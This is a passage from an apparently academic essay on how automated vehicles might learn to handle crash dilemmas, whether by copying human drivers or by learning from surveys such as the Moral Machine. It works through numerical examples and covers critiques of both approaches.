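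A reflex can still express something the driver values. Sütfeld and colleagues describe the psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that some moral judgements come from values people have learned to attach to actions through experience, while others come from predicting outcomes. Years of careful driving could teach someone to attach a strong value to braking for people, and a driving policy could usefully learn that habit. But hardly anyone has practised choosing between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist, so drivers have had little chance to learn to value either choice.

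Combining data from many drivers also removes some mistakes. If 12% of drivers accidentally hit the obstacle when the next lane is empty, a policy that takes the most common action still avoids it, because the other 88% did. This removes random slips but not mistakes that most drivers share, such as braking when only steering would help.

### The view from the driver's seat

Drivers are at risk themselves, so self-protection could influence their recorded choices. In the example, braking poses no risk to the occupant, while the tree poses a risk of 0.36. If drivers avoid the tree for that reason, a vehicle that copies them will favour its own occupants even though nobody decided it should.

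The available recordings do not establish this, though it is plausible. Goodall's driver who pushes another car into oncoming traffic is hypothetical, and the virtual-reality study did not let participants sacrifice themselves. The 75 cases would look the same whether the drivers braked out of habit or to save themselves.

Drivers also have a limited view from their seats. A driver who stays in the lane may not know that the lane to the left is empty, whereas an automated vehicle with sensors on all sides can usually detect this. A copy trained on such drivers could learn to ignore an escape route that they would have taken if they had seen it.

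### Many drivers, several principles

Even if every driver acted on a principle, they might not all act on the same one. Suppose 40% of drivers minimise total expected harm, 30% minimise the highest individual risk and 30% avoid the most severe possible injury. In the emergency in the table, 40% brake, 30% swerve left and 30% swerve right. The copy brakes, as the first group would.

In another emergency, the second and third groups might agree on a manoeuvre that the first rejects. Together they make up 60%, so the copy would follow them. It would then have followed the rule of minimising total harm in one case and broken it in the other, depending on which groups agreed.

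The virtual-reality study also pooled its participants, which can produce inconsistent preferences. When Sütfeld and colleagues analysed each pair of obstacles separately, people with four seconds to choose favoured a goat over a boar, a boar over a deer and a deer over a goat, so no single ranking fits all three results. This cycle was probably due to chance, because 909 trials across 153 pairs is only about six per pair, but a copy trained on too few examples would reproduce such a cycle.

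Following the majority might be a fair principle if the people affected knew that they were voting. Drivers in an emergency do not know this, and pedestrians and cyclists cannot vote through driving logs on what the car should do.

### One manoeuvre, many possible motives

Developers could try to infer the drivers' values from their actions and then apply those values consistently. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts the first step by looking for a reward that would explain the drivers' behaviour. But many different rewards explain the same behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good.

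The 75 drivers who braked show the problem. Suppose each driver minimises this cost:

cost = w × occupant's expected harm + everyone else's expected harm

The weight w is 1 for a driver who treats everyone equally and more than 1 for one who favours the occupant. The penalty is 0.30 for braking, 0.02w + 0.31 for swerving left and 0.36w for swerving right. Braking has the lowest penalty for any w above about 0.83, so an impartial driver (w = 1) and a selfish one (w = 10) would both brake.

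The two drivers would act differently if the tree were a soft hedge, with a severity of 0.2 instead of 0.4. The weighted harm of hitting the hedge would be 0.18w, which is 0.18 for the impartial driver and 1.8 for the selfish one, so the impartial driver would hit the hedge and the selfish one would brake. A policy trained only on the tree has no evidence about which driver to copy at the hedge, but it still has to act.

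More varied recordings would help narrow the estimate of w. If the same driver hit the hedge, w would have to be below about 1.67, which would rule out extreme selfishness. But this calculation assumes that the driver compared the options and estimated the risks correctly. If the driver braked by reflex, or thought the hedge was a wall, the estimate would be wrong. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, one that scores it well above the alternatives. This gives a way to select a reward, but it doesn't show what the driver cared about.

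### Common is not the same as justified

Even if all of these difficulties were solved and a developer knew exactly what most drivers do and why, that would not settle whether a car should do the same. Austin's drivers illegally pass thousands of stopped school buses each year, but the frequency of the practice does not make it acceptable.

What most drivers do can still be evidence of good practice. If nearly all drivers leave more room when they pass a cyclist on a wet road, they have probably learned that it works, because they make such choices often and can see some of the results. Few people experience more than one or two serious emergencies, and those who do seldom find out what a different manoeuvre would have done. Common practice is therefore weakest as evidence in emergencies, where a principle of harm distribution is meant to settle the choice.

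### When copying people is reasonable

One advantage of copying human drivers is that people know roughly what to expect from them. A cyclist in the opposite lane assumes that an oncoming car will stay on its own side, and a pedestrian who jumps back towards the kerb assumes that the car will not follow her there. Predictability matters most when others still have time to adjust. In the last half-second they don't, but they may already have acted on their expectations, which gives the vehicle a reason to stay in its lane when two options are otherwise about equally good.

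That is a reason for a car to behave predictably, whether or not it learns to do so by copying. A car with a written rule to brake in its lane whenever the options are about equally good would be easier to predict than one that swerved in one emergency out of five.

The law also judges drivers by comparison with other people, but the British standard is a careful and competent driver, so a common habit can still count as careless. SHRP 2 as a whole is a poor model of that standard, because many of its near misses began with the recorded driver's own mistake. A developer could bring the copy closer to the standard by selecting good examples, but somebody would first have to decide which reactions were good.

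People usually excuse a driver who makes a bad choice in a fraction of a second, as Sütfeld and colleagues note. A developer has months to decide how the software should respond, and the same software may run in thousands of cars. Copying a reaction that is excusable in a frightened driver can therefore still be poor design.

The best defence of copying is that braking in the lane is often right under any principle. Suppose the pedestrian steps out further ahead, so that braking leaves only a 10% chance of hitting her, at a severity of 0.2, while the risks of swerving stay the same. Braking now has a total expected harm of 0.02, the lowest individual risk and the lowest possible severity. Every principle in the table then favours braking, which is also what the drivers and the copy do. The same is probably true of many of the numerous rear-end conflicts in SHRP 2, where early braking protects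 the people in both cars.

Agreement ends when the car can no longer stop in time and swerving would reduce the harm or move it to someone else. If the next lane is empty, copying the usual reaction means hitting a person whom the car could have avoided. Goodall points out that combining braking with swerving is often more effective at highway speeds, and software can calculate this manoeuvre faster and more precisely than a driver can. If the next lane contains a cyclist, software can still help estimate how likely and how severe each collision would be, but the developer has to supply the principle for choosing between them.

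## The Moral Machine: learning a rule from millions of survey answers

A developer who has to supply the principle for an emergency could ask the public what a car should do. Researchers can invent as many emergencies as they like for these surveys.

### Thirteen dilemmas at a time

The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses the 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made on the site by December 2017.

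In every dilemma, a driverless car is about to crash and somebody will die. The visitor sees two pictures and clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy inside the car.

Software builds the dilemmas from a set of 20 characters, including a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat, and puts one to five characters on each side. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six preferences twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

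This variation is an advantage over recordings of traffic. If a driver swerves away from a child, researchers cannot tell from the log whether the child's age made a difference. The Moral Machine varies which side children are on and who is with them, so researchers can separate the effect of age from everything else.

### What people preferred

Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. Since one side always lives and the other dies, people spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

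Moral Machine users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally, and had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, also found that people generally spared the greater number when they drove a virtual car.

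The researchers compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three broad groups. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern group, mainly Latin America, France and some places with French influence, had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

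The groups differed mostly in the strength of these preferences, but that can be enough to change a decision. If people in one country would sacrifice two old people for a child and people in another would not, a carmaker that followed local opinion would need different software in each country.

Local opinion can also reflect local injustice. People in countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to social status. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they were used to seeing rules broken.

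### Who took part

The participants chose to visit the website, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Among those who gave personal details, 27% were women. The researchers adjusted the American answers to match the country's mix of age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers.

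The preferences were also in the same direction among men and women, older and younger people, and religious and non-religious people. The unbalanced sample is therefore probably not the survey's most serious weakness. However, people who enjoy an online game about fatal crashes may differ from their neighbours in ways that age and income do not capture, and the adjustment cannot correct for those differences.

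### From answers to a decision rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine data to build a system that can choose for a car. They had 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million people, whom they call voters.

The system first learns a separate model of each voter's preferences. It describes every option with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men would die and whether the victims are passengers. The voter's model gives each number a weight. Noothigattu and colleagues use a utility, where higher is better, but the calculation works the same way with a penalty:

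penalty of an option = weight₁ × number₁ + weight₂ × number₂ + …

probability that the voter chooses X over Z = Φ(penalty of Z − penalty of X)

Φ comes from the bell curve and turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.84 and a difference of 2 gives 0.98. For each voter, the system looks for the weights that make that person's answers most probable.

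It then averages the weights of all the voters into a single model. In an emergency, the car uses the average weights to calculate each option's penalty and chooses the option with the lowest. The researchers prove that common voting rules applied to the average model would all allow this option, so nobody has to decide which voting rule the car should use. Averaging in advance also saves time, because a car cannot run 1.3 million models in a fraction of a second.

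### Three voters

Suppose there are only three voters, Ana, Ben and Carla, and each voter's model has two weights, one applied to each passenger death and one to each pedestrian death. The car can either hit a wall and kill its one passenger or stay on course and kill two pedestrians.

| Model | Weight per passenger | Weight per pedestrian | Penalty for the wall | Penalty for staying on course | Choice |
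|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Wall |
| Ben | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Wall |
| Carla | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | Stay on course |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on course |

Under the average model, the car kills the two pedestrians, although two of the three voters would choose the wall. If the individual models vote instead, the wall wins with 56%, because Ana and Ben each choose it with a probability of 0.84 and Carla with a probability of almost 0. The results differ because Carla's large weight for passengers pulls the average strongly towards her view, while her vote counts no more than Ana's or Ben's.

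To find out how often disagreements like the one in the table occur, the researchers compared the average model's choice with the result of a vote based on the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten, so the average is a good shortcut for the vote.

The 98.2% is not evidence that the models predict what people would really choose. The system had to estimate 23 weights for each voter from only about 14 answers, so very different sets of weights could fit the same person's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few. In a simulation with only ten weights per voter, the learned models picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100. Later research improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights follow a common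 pattern, so each voter's model could draw on other voters' answers.

A less obvious problem with the weights is that nobody asked Carla how strongly she feels about passengers. In this kind of model, consistent answers produce large weights, so a person who protects passengers every time has more influence on the average than one whose choices vary. That may be reasonable if consistency is a sign of conviction, but Carla may have been consistent only because she clicked through the dilemmas using one simple rule.

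### Whether a majority can supply a principle

Noothigattu and colleagues note that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on the right principles. Because a car still has to do something, they propose using society's combined opinion instead. They would use it only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the choice.

As with drivers, pooling many people reduces the effect of one person's careless answers but cannot remove a prejudice that most of them share.

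*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises going from describing preferences to automating decisions. It cites Awad as saying that the Moral Machine was originally meant only to describe what people prefer. Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's choices "credible", but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision is not necessarily an ethical one.

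That paper also points out that leaving race out of the dilemmas was itself an ethical choice. It was surely the right choice, but the researchers could not have learned it from the survey, because before collecting any answers they had to decide which differences between people a car might be allowed to consider. They included gender and social status, which Noothigattu and colleagues concede is open to dispute.

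### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gives visitors no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affects the result. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should save, as in the Moral Machine. The other could also answer that the car should treat both sets of people equally.

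When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives.

In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers argue that the wording favoured equality. The first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Someone could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

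Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral wording on 843 Americans. It described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. When some people were crossing illegally, however, 53.1% preferred to spare those who obeyed the law.

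The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from sliders that users could move after finishing a session. Each slider covered one preference, and its middle position meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most users still favoured the young.

The two studies' results therefore match on gender, fitness and status but differ on age. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier answers, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle. But so many people favoured the young that the starting position may not fully explain the preference.

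The social status result matters most for a system that learns from choices. Users spared high-status characters more often in the dilemmas, but wanted equal treatment when they could state their preference directly. A car trained on the dilemmas would therefore learn a bias that the same users reject.

### When the public and the law disagree

A preference for sparing the young also conflicts with the German rules, which forbid a car from distinguishing between people by age. Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy" and that policymakers should not treat the survey data as the final word. They do not conclude that Germany should change its rules.

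The Moral Machine researchers think the survey helps governments prepare for public reaction. In their view, a government that forbids driverless cars to consider age will have to explain why, and should expect anger the first time one kills a child to spare an adult. This is a reasonable use for a survey, and it doesn't require the public to be right. But to predict that anger, a government also needs to know whether people would object to equal treatment, and for age, the Moral Machine's results and Bigman and Gray's differ on that question.

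The voting system could also follow the German ban. A developer could replace the separate counts of girls, elderly men and other human characters with a single count of people and relearn the weights. The car would then consider how many people are at risk and where they are, but not who they are. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car of roughly this kind to one that also considered age, gender and status.

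### Certain deaths and uncertain ones

Both the survey and the voting system assume that the car knows exactly who is in front of it and who will die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say it kept the project manageable. A car's sensors may be able to tell a child from an adult, but they cannot identify a doctor or a criminal.

A larger problem is that the survey treats outcomes as certain, whereas a real car has to compare risks. Suppose the car from the three-voter example has one passenger and faces one pedestrian. Hitting the wall gives the passenger a 5% chance of dying, and braking gives the pedestrian a 90% chance. If the system ignores these probabilities, the penalty is 3 for hitting the wall and 1 for braking, so the car brakes and probably kills the pedestrian. If it multiplies the penalties by the probabilities, they become 0.15 and 0.90, and the car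 hits the wall.

Multiplying is clearly better here, but it assumes that people consider a 5% chance of death one-twentieth as bad as certain death, which the survey did not test. "The Folly of Trolleys", Heather Roff's Brookings paper, mentions well-known experiments in which people's choices between gambles do not follow this kind of calculation. A survey about certain deaths therefore cannot show which risks people would accept.

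The dilemmas also leave out injuries and cyclists. In the earlier example with the pedestrian, the cyclist and the tree, the Moral Machine data could not represent most of the differences between the three manoeuvres.

### A car that other people should buy

People may also approve of a rule without wanting it to apply to them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second survey, average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

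Participants were much less willing to own such a car. In the third survey, people imagined riding with a family member and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In another survey, people were happy for others to have cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save ten people, but less keen to buy one themselves.

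Making the rule compulsory would stop buyers from choosing a more selfish car, but most participants opposed this too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a regulation meant to save lives could therefore cause deaths by delaying a safer technology. For example, if driverless cars saved 1,000 lives a year and the regulation saved another 10, a one-month delay would lead to about 83 deaths, and the regulation would take more than eight years to save that many lives.

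The answers date from 2015 and concern cars that nobody could buy at the time, and the researchers say that opinion may change. The result also applies less directly to robotaxis, because their passengers do not choose the software, although they can decline to ride. In the European Union, a car that protected its passengers regardless of the harm to others would already break the rules.

The designers of a system that learns from surveys have to choose which of these answers to train it on. A system trained on what people consider moral would learn to sacrifice the passenger to save ten pedestrians, while one trained on what they would buy would learn to protect the passenger. The moral answer is the better basis for a rule, because the pedestrians have no say in what the passenger buys. But a manufacturer has a financial reason to prefer the answer about buying.

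### Do trolley problems distract from ordinary driving?

Roff thinks the whole approach misunderstands how a driverless car makes decisions. The car makes a long series of decisions with incomplete information, whereas someone in a trolley problem makes one decision and knows what each option will do. Roff expects many cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the car keeps estimating how likely each possible situation is and chooses actions based on the reward it expects over time.

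Training such a car on trolley problems would take hundreds or thousands of examples, and somebody would have to mark the right answer in each. "Unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help," Roff writes. In Roff's view, a survey does not supply those answers because it records what people think, which may differ from what morality requires.

Roff would rather examine the objectives that engineers choose, and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich wants more attention to everyday driving choices, such as speed and distance. The collisions in San Francisco and Santa Monica support this view.

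The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose argument Roff discusses, defends the thought experiments because they isolate one question at a time, such as whether the number of deaths matters. Lin also holds programmers more responsible than drivers for a bad decision, because programmers have time to think.

Ordinary driving raises some of the same questions as a trolley problem, but with smaller risks. Awad and colleagues note that even when harm is only possible, a car has to divide the risk among the people on the road. Suppose a car drives between a cyclist on its right and a truck on its left. If it stays in the middle of its lane, it seriously injures the cyclist in 3 of every 10 million passes and its own passenger in 1. If it drives 30 centimetres further left, it seriously injures the cyclist in 1 and the passenger in 2.

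Across a billion passes, moving left reduces the number of injured cyclists from 300 to 100 and raises the number of injured passengers from 100 to 200, so the total falls from 400 to 300. A developer who chooses the car's position in the lane is therefore choosing between cyclists and passengers, even though no single pass looks like a dilemma.

The same applies to speed. Suppose a car is passing a parked van, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child will run out from behind it. If that happens, the car will hit the child half the time at normal speed and one time in ten if it has slowed down. With a penalty of 3 for the delay and 10,000 for hitting a child, keeping its speed has an expected penalty of 5 and slowing down has one of 4, so the car slows down. If the developer sets the collision penalty at 5,000 instead, the expected penalties are 2.5 and 3.5, and the car keeps its speed.

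Roff is right that these choices deserve more attention than runaway trolleys, because they occur on every trip and affect far more people. But the developer still has to answer the trolley question of how much a pedestrian's risk counts against a passenger's risk or delay.

The Moral Machine's answers cannot supply that number directly. Noothigattu and colleagues give the reason in a comment on a similar project about kidney patients. People might all think a young patient's life only slightly more valuable than an old patient's and still choose the young patient nearly every time. A 0.9 probability of choosing the young patient therefore does not mean that people value that life nine times as much. To set the car's speed or its distance from a cyclist, researchers would have to ask how much extra risk or delay people would accept to make someone else safer. Geisslinger's survey in Munich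 asked about shared risks, but with probabilities far higher than those of ordinary driving.
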